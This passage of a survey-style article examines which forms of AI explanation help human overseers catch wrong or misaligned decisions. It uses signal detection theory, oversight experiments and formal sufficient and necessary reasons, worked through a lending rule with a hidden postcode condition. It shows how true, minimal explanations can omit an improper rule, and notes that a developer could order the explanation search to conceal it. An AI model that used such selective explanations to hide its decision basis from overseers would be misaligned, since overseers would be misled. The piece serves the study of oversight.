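# Which forms of explanation help human overseers detect a misaligned AI decision

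## How can we tell whether an explanation helped someone catch a bad decision?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor a system and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. One way it can work, they write, is error detection, in which a person notices inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that the mere presence of a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

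An overseer is a person who reviews an AI system's decisions and can accept, reject or escalate them. A common proposal for helping overseers is to have the system explain its decisions. An explanation may list facts that were enough to settle the decision, or facts without which the system would have decided differently. It may also keep the list as short as possible, or compare the decision with one the system could have made instead. We need experiments to tell whether any of these forms helps overseers, but many experiments on explanations have measured something else, such as whether people liked them.

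### Wrong decisions and misaligned decisions

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) tell the story of Jane, a retired 67-year-old who asks a bank for a loan to renovate her home. An AI system rejects her application. The stated reasons are her credit score and financial history, but Jane has always been careful with money, and she wonders whether her age or retirement affected the decision.

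A loan officer reviewing the refusal before it went out would have had to check for two separate problems. The refusal might be a wrong decision, meaning that its outcome is incorrect by the standard of the task, whatever the cause. Here, that would mean Jane would have repaid the loan. It might also be a misaligned decision, meaning that it serves an aim or follows a rule that the system's principals (the people on whose behalf it acts, here the bank) would reject. If the system turns down everyone over sixty-five and Jane is a poor risk anyway, the refusal is correct but still misaligned. If the system misread a digit in her pension, the refusal may be wrong even though the system followed no bad rule.

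Gaube and her co-authors separate technical failures from normative ones, such as discriminatory outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly treats detecting inaccurate outputs and detecting unfair outputs as separate problems. Of the problems this literature studies, unfairness is the closest to misalignment, but it is narrower, since a system can pursue an aim its principals would reject without treating any group unfairly.

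Before counting how many bad decisions people caught, an experimenter has to settle which decisions were bad. An answer key or a repayment record is enough to identify wrong decisions. To identify misaligned ones, the experimenter must know why the system decided as it did, which in practice usually means planting a bad rule in the system. An experimenter who scores by outcomes alone will mark the loan officer down for spotting the age rule and rejecting the system's refusal of Jane's loan, because the refusal was "correct". Every experiment described below scores by outcomes or by opinion, so all of this evidence concerns ordinary errors.

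### The four outcomes

An overseer can accept or reject an AI decision, and the decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis of AI-assisted decisions on these four outcomes.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer accepts** | Correct acceptance | Overreliance |
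| **Overseer rejects** | Underreliance | Correct rejection: a catch |

Overreliance is accepting the AI's decision when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself. Another is not knowing enough to see the mistake.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where the AI model had low confidence, people who saw its suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they distinguished only weakly between good and bad suggestions. People who rejected a wrong suggestion usually failed to correct the error, giving the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

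Some researchers ask people to decide on their own before showing them the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this design to define overreliance more strictly, counting only people who began with the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The design isolates the effect of the advice, but Schoeffer and his co-authors point out that many real settings include no independent human decision beforehand, and that people may cling to their first guess. A loan officer reviewing a pile of finished refusals has made no such earlier decision, so the simpler situation in the table applies.

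### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose the officer reviews 100 decisions, of which 20 are bad, and flags some for rejection. The hit rate is the share of bad decisions the officer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good decisions the officer flags. Without any explanation, the officer flags 10 bad decisions and 16 good ones. With explanation A, the officer flags 14 bad and 32 good, and with explanation B, 14 bad and 16 good.

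Both explanations raise the number of bad decisions the officer catches from 10 to 14, but A also doubles the number of good decisions the officer flags. If a study counted only catches, the two explanations would look equally good. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell signals from noise, separates the two effects.

The theory starts from the idea that each decision leaves the overseer with an impression of how suspect it is. Bad decisions leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, and those of good and bad decisions overlap. The overseer sets a threshold and rejects whatever exceeds it. If the impressions of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

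d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.7) ≈ 0.52 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. If the threshold lies t standard deviations above the centre of the curve for good decisions, then z(false-alarm rate) = −t and z(hit rate) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first from the second cancels t and leaves d′, so the result doesn't depend on the threshold.

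| | Bad flagged (of 20) | Good flagged (of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 74% |
| Explanation A | 14 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 62% |
| Explanation B | 14 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 78% |

Explanation A made the officer more suspicious of every decision, and sensitivity (d′) fell slightly. Explanation B made bad decisions easier to tell from good ones. One officer and 100 decisions would not be enough to establish either result, because with only 20 bad decisions each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3. Experiments need many people or many decisions.

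The theory also provides a measure of the overseer's suspicion, called the criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The lower the criterion, the less evidence the overseer needs before rejecting a decision. It falls from 0.42 to −0.14 with explanation A.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found something close to explanation A, though their overseers were language models rather than people. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, and each flawed recommendation broke exactly one. A customer review exposing the flaw was always on screen. The researchers varied how detailed an account the overseer saw of the recommending assistant's work, from none to a walk through every requirement, and whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. The models detected over 99% of the flawed recommendations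 in every condition. However, as the account grew more detailed, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while the rate barely changed in two of the five. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced wrongful rejections, but the susceptible models still made some, and made more as the account grew more detailed. Because detection had almost no room to rise or fall, the experiment shows that an explanation can make overseers more suspicious, but it provides little evidence about explanations of errors that are hard to see.

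Chen's team also checked that the catches were genuine, and 98% of them identified the requirement that the recommendation had broken. Few experiments with people include such a check. It would matter a lot for misaligned decisions, because an overseer who is merely suspicious can reject one without knowing what is wrong with it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. It splits the person's losses, compared with an ideally rational decision-maker, into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In this framework, an explanation that helps an overseer detect errors has to reduce the second part.

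### Why accuracy can mislead

An officer who accepted all 100 decisions without reading them would score 80% in the table's last column, higher than the score in any row, but would catch none of the bad ones.

When a decision has two possible outcomes and rejecting it means reversing it, the formulas of Schoeffer and his colleagues imply that the final accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases the person rightly rejects, minus the share the person wrongly rejects. Under explanation B, the officer makes 14 right rejections and 16 wrong ones, so the final accuracy is two points below the AI's. Yet a bank might accept 16 needless second reviews to stop 14 bad decisions. Accuracy counts rejecting a good decision and accepting a bad one as equally serious mistakes, but they seldom are in oversight.

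An explanation can therefore raise accuracy by making people agree with the AI more. If explanation C were so reassuring that the officer flagged only 4 bad decisions and 4 good ones, accuracy would rise from 74% to 80%, while catches would fall from 10 to 4 and d′ would dip to about 0.80. In the mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general readiness to take the AI's advice likewise improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can harm it when the person is more accurate. As AI systems get better, accuracy therefore becomes a worse guide to whether anyone is overseeing them.

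The kinds of errors people make can also change while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their decision criterion, which reflects how much evidence they required, dropped by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when an explanation and uncertainty cues came with it. It did not shift significantly for people who explored the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation. Task knowledge improved sensitivity but did not protect against the shift. Because participants were detecting themes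 rather than AI errors, these results do not measure how often people catch bad AI decisions.

### Why preference and trust can mislead

Many studies ask people which explanation they prefer, and people have often chosen contrastive explanations, which set the decision against an alternative. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, compared two kinds of text explaining the output of a simple AI model. One followed the model's steps, and the other also addressed a reason the reader might have had to expect a different result. Across 205 judgements about nursery admissions, people preferred the contrastive text 112 times and the basic one 45 times. Across 252 judgements about customers leaving a telephone company, the count was 117 to 78. The contrastive texts were about twice as long, which may account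 for some of their appeal.

The preference was clearest when the prediction had surprised the reader. In those cases, the contrastive text also made people more willing to act on the prediction. On a five-point scale, their willingness rose from 2.87 to 3.40 for the nursery and from 2.83 to 3.25 for the telephone company. This seems desirable in a customer-facing product, but it could be a problem for an overseer. Surprise is often the first sign that something is wrong, and an explanation that removes it will do so whether or not the prediction is right. The study did not test whether people could spot wrong predictions, so it does not show whether contrastive text makes them harder to catch.

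Ahn and Alikhani found no general preference for contrastive explanations. They asked 698 people to rank six types of explanation in scenarios such as medical diagnosis, film recommendation and a refused loan. A "complete" explanation, which lists all the causes, ranked first overall on every quality they asked about, including trust and usefulness. For the loan refusal, however, people preferred to be told what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who got it. That makes sense for an applicant, who wants to know what to do next, but a loan officer checking the refusal wants to know whether it should stand. About a fifth of the participants also explained their rankings by pointing to particular facts that an explanation mentioned, often ones they already believed should count, such as income. An explanation that mentioned income could satisfy these readers even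 if the system had actually decided on age.

Measures of trust have a similar defect. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but more overreliant (0.22). Both would follow if these people agreed with the AI more, although correlations cannot establish that. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the research in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on an AI in the right cases. Out of 729 search results, 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance.

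*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people can prefer an explanation that leaves them worse at catching errors. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, wrong a quarter of the time, offered an answer with one of two explanations: a list of the ingredients it had recognised, or four photographs of meals it considered similar. The 65 people who saw both kinds trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, and 63% preferred them. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% of the time with the lists. When it was right, the figures were 78% and 81%, a difference that chance could explain. We can use these group averages to estimate d′, a measure of how well people told wrong AI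 answers from right ones, by counting correct answers when the AI was wrong as hits and incorrect answers when it was right as false alarms. This gives roughly 1.10 for the photographs and 0.83 for the lists. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so measuring it alone would have missed the difference in how often people caught errors.

A companion experiment with 183 people used a proxy task, an easier-to-study substitute for the real one, in which participants predicted what the AI would decide. They preferred and trusted the photographs, but the two explanations led to equally good predictions, so the proxy task did not reveal the difference in catching errors. Buçinca and her co-authors suspect the tasks gave different results because predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, while people making the decision themselves can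 skim it and accept the AI's answer. When eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, most preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about what they saw.

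## What do sufficient, necessary, minimal and contrastive explanations say?

We can use a toy lending rule to define each form of explanation and what it guarantees. Suppose the system at Jane's bank approves applicants who have a high income and low debt, or who live in a favoured postcode. The bank wants income and debt to count, but would reject the postcode condition if it knew about it.

Two people apply for loans. Ruth has a high income, low debt and a favoured postcode, and the system approves her. Colin has a low income, low debt and an ordinary postcode, and the system refuses him. A rule that ignored postcodes would also have approved Ruth and refused Colin, so neither decision is wrong by the bank's own standard. Both decisions are still misaligned, and a loan officer can discover this only by learning that the system uses postcodes.

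Logicians have proved results about the facts an explanation contains, but not about how people respond to it. These results apply to both misaligned and wrong decisions.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Ruth's high income and low debt form one, since anyone with both gets the loan. Her favoured postcode is also sufficient on its own. Colin's low income and ordinary postcode together guarantee his refusal, and his low debt did not contribute to it. His low income alone isn't sufficient, because a low earner in a favoured postcode gets the loan.

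To put this formally, treat the system as a function f that takes a case x, made up of several facts, and returns a decision f(x). Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a set of facts S as a sufficient reason if

f(S from x, rest from z) = f(x) for every possible case z.

In other words, we keep the facts in S, replace all the others with anything we like, and always get the same decision.

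Researchers have several names for this idea. Many papers use the term "abductive explanations", following Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning back from an observation to the conditions that would account for it. Other papers use "prime implicant explanations". In logic, a prime implicant is a combination of conditions that makes a formula true and would no longer guarantee this if any condition were removed. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) adds that a sufficient reason must consist of facts about the case at hand. For example, a favoured postcode is a prime implicant of the approval rule, but it can't be a reason for approving someone who lives elsewhere. Most of these papers' definitions also require that the set contain nothing superfluous.

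All these definitions depend only on which decision the system gives for each input. Suppose the bank's software checks the postcode first and approves Ruth's loan because hers is favoured, without checking her income or debt. Her high income and low debt are still a sufficient reason for the approval, although they played no part in it. An officer who reads "high income and low debt" learns something true about the system but may still draw a false conclusion about how it reached this decision.

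### Necessary reasons

A necessary reason is a set of facts, at least one of which must hold for the decision to stand if the rest of the case stays the same. Changing them all can therefore reverse the decision. Reversing Ruth's approval requires changing her postcode and either her income or her debt, so her necessary reasons are {income, postcode} and {debt, postcode}. Either a high income or a favoured postcode would reverse Colin's refusal, so his current income and his current postcode are each a necessary reason on their own.

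The formal condition swaps the roles of the two cases:

f(S from z, rest from x) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible case z.

Here we keep everything except S and ask whether some change to S alone would alter the decision.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call this form a contrastive explanation and say it answers "Why not?", while a sufficient reason answers "Why?". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, proved that these contrastive explanations are the same sets as what they call necessary reasons.

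Changing a necessary reason "can" reverse the decision, but not every change does. Darwiche and Ji give the example of an admissions system that rejects a college applicant. The applicant's medium grade average and failed essay together form a necessary reason for the rejection. If the applicant had passed the essay and had high grades, the decision would have changed, but with a passed essay and low grades, the system would still have rejected the application, on different grounds. In the lending rule, each fact has only two possible values, so it can change in only one way and the reversal is certain.

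Some papers use "necessary" more narrowly. Darwiche and Hirth call a fact necessary only if it occurs in every sufficient reason, as do Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. By this definition, Colin's income and postcode were both necessary, but nothing about Ruth was, because her two sufficient reasons have no fact in common.

| | Ruth (approved) | Colin (refused) |
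|---|---|---|
| Facts | High income, low debt, favoured postcode | Low income, low debt, ordinary postcode |
| Sufficient reasons with nothing superfluous | {income, debt} and {postcode} | {income, postcode} |
| Necessary reasons with nothing superfluous | {income, postcode} and {debt, postcode} | {income} and {postcode} |

Suppose an officer reviews Ruth's approval and receives the sufficient reason "high income and low debt". This reason is true and contains no unnecessary facts, but it gives no hint of the postcode rule. Either of her necessary reasons would have included the postcode.

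The reverse is true for Colin. His only sufficient reason includes the postcode, but an officer who reads only "had his income been high, the system would have approved him" would see nothing wrong. So we can't rely on one form of explanation to reveal the flaw.

### Minimal and smallest explanations

An explanation is minimal if we can't remove any fact from it and still guarantee the decision. Without this requirement, the definition of a sufficient reason would be nearly useless, since the complete list of facts about a case always guarantees the decision. The smallest explanation is the one with the fewest facts. Bassan, Huang and Katz call minimal explanations subset-minimal and the smallest ones cardinally minimal. Every smallest explanation is minimal, but there can be minimal explanations with more facts. Ruth's {income, debt} is minimal because neither fact is enough alone, but {postcode}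 is a smaller explanation.

Asking for the smallest sufficient reason would reveal the postcode in Ruth's case, but it would not do so under every rule. Suppose the system instead approved anyone with a high income, and also anyone with both low debt and a favoured postcode. Ruth's minimal sufficient reasons would then be {income} and {debt, postcode}, and the smallest would omit the postcode. Her minimal necessary reasons would be {income, debt} and {income, postcode}, so a necessary reason could omit it too.

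### How the two forms are related

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in 2020 that the full list of minimal sufficient reasons determines the full list of minimal necessary reasons, and vice versa. Each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the minimal necessary reasons. This means it shares at least one fact with every minimal necessary reason, but would no longer do so if any of its facts were removed. Likewise, each minimal necessary reason is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient reasons.

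Ruth's necessary reasons are {income, postcode} and {debt, postcode}. We can pick a fact from each set by choosing the postcode, which is in both, or by choosing income from one and debt from the other. These two choices, {postcode} and {income, debt}, are her sufficient reasons. Colin's necessary reasons, {income} and {postcode}, share no facts, so we have to pick both, and {income, postcode} is his only sufficient reason.

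A sufficient reason and a necessary reason for the same decision must share at least one fact. If they didn't, we could reverse the decision by changing the facts in the necessary reason while leaving the sufficient reason intact, but a sufficient reason guarantees the decision as long as its facts hold. Conversely, any set of facts that overlaps every necessary reason is sufficient. The facts outside the set contain no complete necessary reason, so changing them cannot reverse the decision.

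An important consequence for oversight is that a fact occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some minimal necessary reason. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) contains this result, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such facts relevant and all others irrelevant. Each fact in a minimal sufficient reason must be the only fact it shares with at least one minimal necessary reason, since otherwise we could drop the fact and the rest would still be sufficient. The same argument works with the two forms exchanged.

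The hitting-set result also tells us when a single explanation is certain to include the postcode:

- Every minimal necessary reason includes it exactly when the postcode alone guarantees the decision, as it does for Ruth.
- Every minimal sufficient reason includes it exactly when changing the postcode alone can reverse the decision, as it can for Colin.

If neither condition holds, as for Ruth under the altered rule, the officer may receive a true and minimal explanation of either form that doesn't mention the postcode.

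### Which explanation does the overseer get?

An officer who read every minimal explanation of a decision, in either form, would see every relevant fact. But officers usually see only one explanation, so how the software selects it can matter as much as its form.

In 2018, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva described a method for finding a minimal sufficient reason. The software starts with all the facts of the case, tries removing each in turn, and discards a fact for good if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. If it tries Ruth's postcode first, the postcode goes, because her income and debt are enough without it, and the result is {income, debt}. If it tries her income first, the income goes, then the debt, and the result is {postcode}. Both results are correct, but the order in which the software tries the facts determines whether the officer learns about the postcode.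 A developer who wanted to conceal the rule in Ruth's case would only need to make the software try the postcode first.

Decisions by real systems have far more explanations to choose from. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues took a model built from many small decision trees and listed every minimal explanation for its decisions on 1,000 German credit records. The average decision had about 59 minimal sufficient reasons and 67 minimal necessary ones, more than anyone reviewing loans would read.

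One remedy is to join all the sufficient reasons into a single statement, which Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason. Ruth's would be "a favoured postcode, or a high income and low debt", which would omit nothing relevant. Darwiche and Ji show that for decision trees and some related models, a computer can build the complete reason directly, and that it can stay compact even when there are extremely many separate reasons. It is unclear whether an officer could understand one that combined 59 reasons.

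The officer could also ask about the postcode directly. Huang and colleagues show that a fact occurs in every sufficient reason exactly when the other facts together don't guarantee the decision, so a single check is enough. It is generally harder to find out whether a fact occurs in at least one minimal sufficient reason, a question that is relevant to formal tests for biased decisions. This can be done quickly for decision trees, but for several other kinds of model no known method is fast in every case.

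### The cost of computing explanations

To find a minimal sufficient reason, the software has to check repeatedly whether a set of facts guarantees the decision. How long this takes depends on the model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard several such tasks are for models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate as the model gets bigger, and "hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

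| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Check that a given set of facts is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |

Researchers generally believe that problems in the bottom right cell would remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. Anyone building a tool for overseers therefore has a practical incentive to settle for a minimal sufficient reason instead of the smallest one, or to offer a change that would reverse the decision.

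Computing these explanations is manageable for small models. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets on a laptop. For models made of many small decision trees, a minimal sufficient reason took an average of 1.5 seconds to compute and contained about nine facts. A minimal necessary reason took 0.8 seconds, and about two facts had to change. For small neural networks, sufficient reasons averaged about twenty facts.

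Those networks had at most 1,121 adjustable parameters, while large language models have billions. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) sped up the search by merging parts of a network that behave alike. They merged them so that a sufficient reason for the reduced network is also one for the original. They still describe the computation needed for large networks as a major challenge. Their guarantee also covers only cases close to the one under review. For a loan, it might cover applicants whose other facts differ slightly from Ruth's, but not everyone who shares her income and debt.

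Methods that need less computation, such as the widely used explanation tool Anchors, test a sample of altered cases and keep a set of facts that nearly always preserves the decision. When Bassan, Elboher and their co-authors tested sampling and other approximate methods, most of the resulting explanations were not sufficient. An experimenter who wants to show people sufficient reasons for a large model's decisions will usually have to accept explanations that meet a weaker standard than the formal definition.

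### Explanations that hold most of the time

Some researchers relax the definition on purpose, because a strict guarantee can require a very long explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz define a probabilistic sufficient reason as a set of facts S for which

P(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where z is a randomly drawn case and δ is a threshold such as 0.95. Setting δ to 1 brings back the strict version. Similarly, a probabilistic contrastive reason is a set of facts that, when we redraw them at random and keep the rest of the case, changes the decision with at least probability δ. The relaxation doesn't make the search easier. Finding even a minimal probabilistic sufficient reason is hard for decision trees, where the strict version is fast.

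Relaxing strict sufficiency to a probability threshold can also remove the fact that the overseer needs. Suppose that 1% of applicants live in a favoured postcode, half have a high income, half have low debt, and these facts are independent. Colin's only strict and minimal sufficient reason is {income, postcode}. But the system refuses 99% of people with a low income, so at a threshold of 0.95 his income alone is sufficient. It becomes his only minimal reason, and the explanation no longer includes his postcode.

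Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure both properties by degree. For a condition c and a decision y, they define

probability of sufficiency = P(decision is y, given that c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds, given that decision is y).

They compare these to precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases it should flag that it does flag. A condition has a high probability of necessity if most cases that end in the decision satisfy it. This differs from asking whether a change would have reversed Ruth's own approval.

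Both of Ruth's reasons have a probability of sufficiency of 1, but their probabilities of necessity differ. Under the assumptions above, the system approves 25.75% of applicants. High income and low debt hold in 97% of those approvals, and the favoured postcode in only 4%. A tool that ranked reasons by their probability of necessity would therefore put income and debt, the respectable reason, above the postcode. If half of all applicants lived in favoured postcodes, the order would flip, even with the same rule and the same applicant. The postcode would then hold in 80% of approvals, and the combination of income and debt in 40%.

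The same framework helps explain feature attribution, a display of which parts of the input counted most towards the decision. Many attribution tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. Watson and colleagues show that a fact's Shapley value is the average amount by which fixing that fact raises the probability of sufficiency, across the sets of facts we might already have fixed.

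For Ruth, fixing all three facts raises the chance of approval from 25.75% to 100%. With 1% of applicants in favoured postcodes, the postcode accounts for about 41 percentage points of that rise, and income and debt account for about 17 each. The officer can see that the postcode counted most, but not that it was enough on its own. For Colin, the postcode accounts for less than one percentage point of the rise in the chance of refusal, so a display of his most important facts would almost certainly leave it out.

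### Three meanings of "contrastive"

Experiments with people use the word "contrastive" for at least three kinds of explanation, and results for one needn't carry over to another.

The meaning closest to the formal definition is a change that would reverse the decision. A minimal necessary reason identifies which facts to change, and a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values, as in "had his income been high, the system would have approved him". Many tools look for the change involving the fewest facts.

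In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose a fuller version, which adds the facts that must stay the same for the reversal to be certain. Their worked example has the same form as Colin's refusal. Applied to him, it gives two statements:

- With a high income, and his debt still low, Colin would get the loan whatever his postcode.
- With a favoured postcode, he would get the loan whatever his income and debt.

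An officer would learn much more from the statement about the postcode than from "a favoured postcode would have changed the decision", because it shows that the postcode overrides everything else. But the extra detail makes explanations longer. In the tests on models built from decision trees, an explanation listed about two facts to change and eight more to hold fixed.

A **contrastive explanation** answers the question "why this rather than that?". Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) gives the example of leaves that turn yellow in November. Someone might ask why they turn yellow in November rather than January, or why they turn yellow rather than blue, and each question needs a different answer.

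When a system can only approve or refuse, each decision has one alternative. With more outcomes, the explanation depends on which alternative the overseer asks about. Suppose a bank gives a large loan to anyone with a high income, a small loan to people with a low income and low debt, and nothing to everyone else. An applicant with a low income and low debt gets the small loan. Their low income explains why they didn't get the large loan, and their low debt explains why they weren't refused. An officer who asks about the wrong alternative may get an accurate answer that is irrelevant to the problem. The hitting-set result doesn't cover questions about a particular alternative, because Ignatiev and colleagues proved it only for a change to any other outcome.

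An explanation can compare a decision with an alternative without stating any change that would reverse the decision. The contrastive texts that Maruf and her colleagues tested did this. The clearest usage is to call such explanations "contrastive" and reserve "counterfactual" for explanations that state a reversing change.

**Arguments on both sides.** A two-sided explanation gives an argument for the decision and one against it. For Colin, the argument for refusal might be that his income is low, and the argument against refusal that his debt is also low. His low debt is an obvious point in his favour, but it appears in none of his minimal sufficient or necessary reasons because it played no part in the refusal. Two-sided explanations can therefore include facts that help an overseer judge whether the decision is right but that the formal definitions would exclude. However, both arguments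 could be sound without mentioning the postcode, because arguments about whether Colin deserves a loan need not include the rule the system followed.

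## What makes an explanation relevant to someone judging a decision?

Several explanations of Ruth's approval can be true, but only some would tell an officer about the postcode behind it. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people select explanations for one another, and we can use their theories to predict when an explanation will help an overseer. The psychological experiments described here don't test those predictions, because they asked people to choose or interpret explanations, not to catch bad decisions.

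### Comparing the decision with the right alternative

Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses a famine in India to show that the answer to a contrastive question depends on the alternative. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. The drought doesn't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, but India's failure to store food might.

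Lipton proposes that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis, a late complication. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Jones did not. Miller's formal definition of contrastive explanation includes a version of this condition. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) analyses and revises that definition.

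Now suppose the loan officer asks why the system refused Colin and approved somebody else. The answer depends on who the other person is:

- If the other applicant has a high income, low debt and an ordinary postcode, the only difference is income.
- If the other applicant has a low income, low debt and a favoured postcode, the only difference is the postcode.

Both answers are correct, but only the second exposes the bad rule. Lipton's theory therefore predicts that a contrastive explanation will help an overseer find a bad rule when the two cases match in everything that should affect the decision and differ in something that should not. If both cases share the suspicious fact, the explanation will omit it. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, in *Explainable AI* (2017), count it as an advantage that someone can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes. This can be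 a drawback for an overseer, because the missing cause may be the improper one.

Lipton also suggests that Jones is a stand-in for Smith as he would have been without paresis, which we can't observe. With software, we can often make a similar comparison by resubmitting Colin's application with a different postcode. But the officer would first have to suspect the postcode, and real applicants differ in many ways at once. Lipton leaves open what an explanation should cite when there are several differences.

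Overseers who ask why an AI system made a decision may not say which alternative they have in mind. In an example from Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would be a reason to do that too. When the alternative is unstated, an AI system has to guess it, and *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) reports no earlier research on how well language models' guesses match people's.

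Some philosophers in Miller's survey deny that every why-question has an implied alternative. They think people typically ask contrastive questions ("why this rather than that?") when something unexpected happens. They also think that questions about a plain fact usually come from curiosity, and that a good answer to one traces an unbroken chain of causes. If they are right, contrastive explanations are better suited to wrong decisions that surprise the overseer than to misaligned decisions that look correct. For example, nothing about Ruth's approval would prompt an officer to ask why the system hadn't refused her.

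### Which cause would a person mention?

Most events have many causes, but people usually mention only one or two. Psychologists call this causal selection. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) examines how this selection depends on what is normal, meaning both what usually happens and what ought to happen. In one scenario, a receptionist's pens are for administrative assistants only, but professors take them too. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving none for the receptionist. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but are less inclined to if professors were also allowed to take pens.

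People tend to cite an abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, but a normal one when either would have been enough. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, describe an experiment in which people watched two balls roll towards barriers, one of which let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the final clip, both balls got through and a third ball went through a gate. When both balls were needed to push the third one through, people said it went through because of the ball that had been unlikely to pass its barrier. When either ball would have been enough, they cited the one that had been likely to pass.

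Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, explain such patterns by supposing that people imagine alternative scenarios, and imagine normal ones more often. When a cause is abnormal, they mostly imagine the situation without it, which tests whether it was necessary. When it is normal, they mostly imagine it present while other things vary, which tests whether it was sufficient. We can write this as

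strength of a cause = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency,

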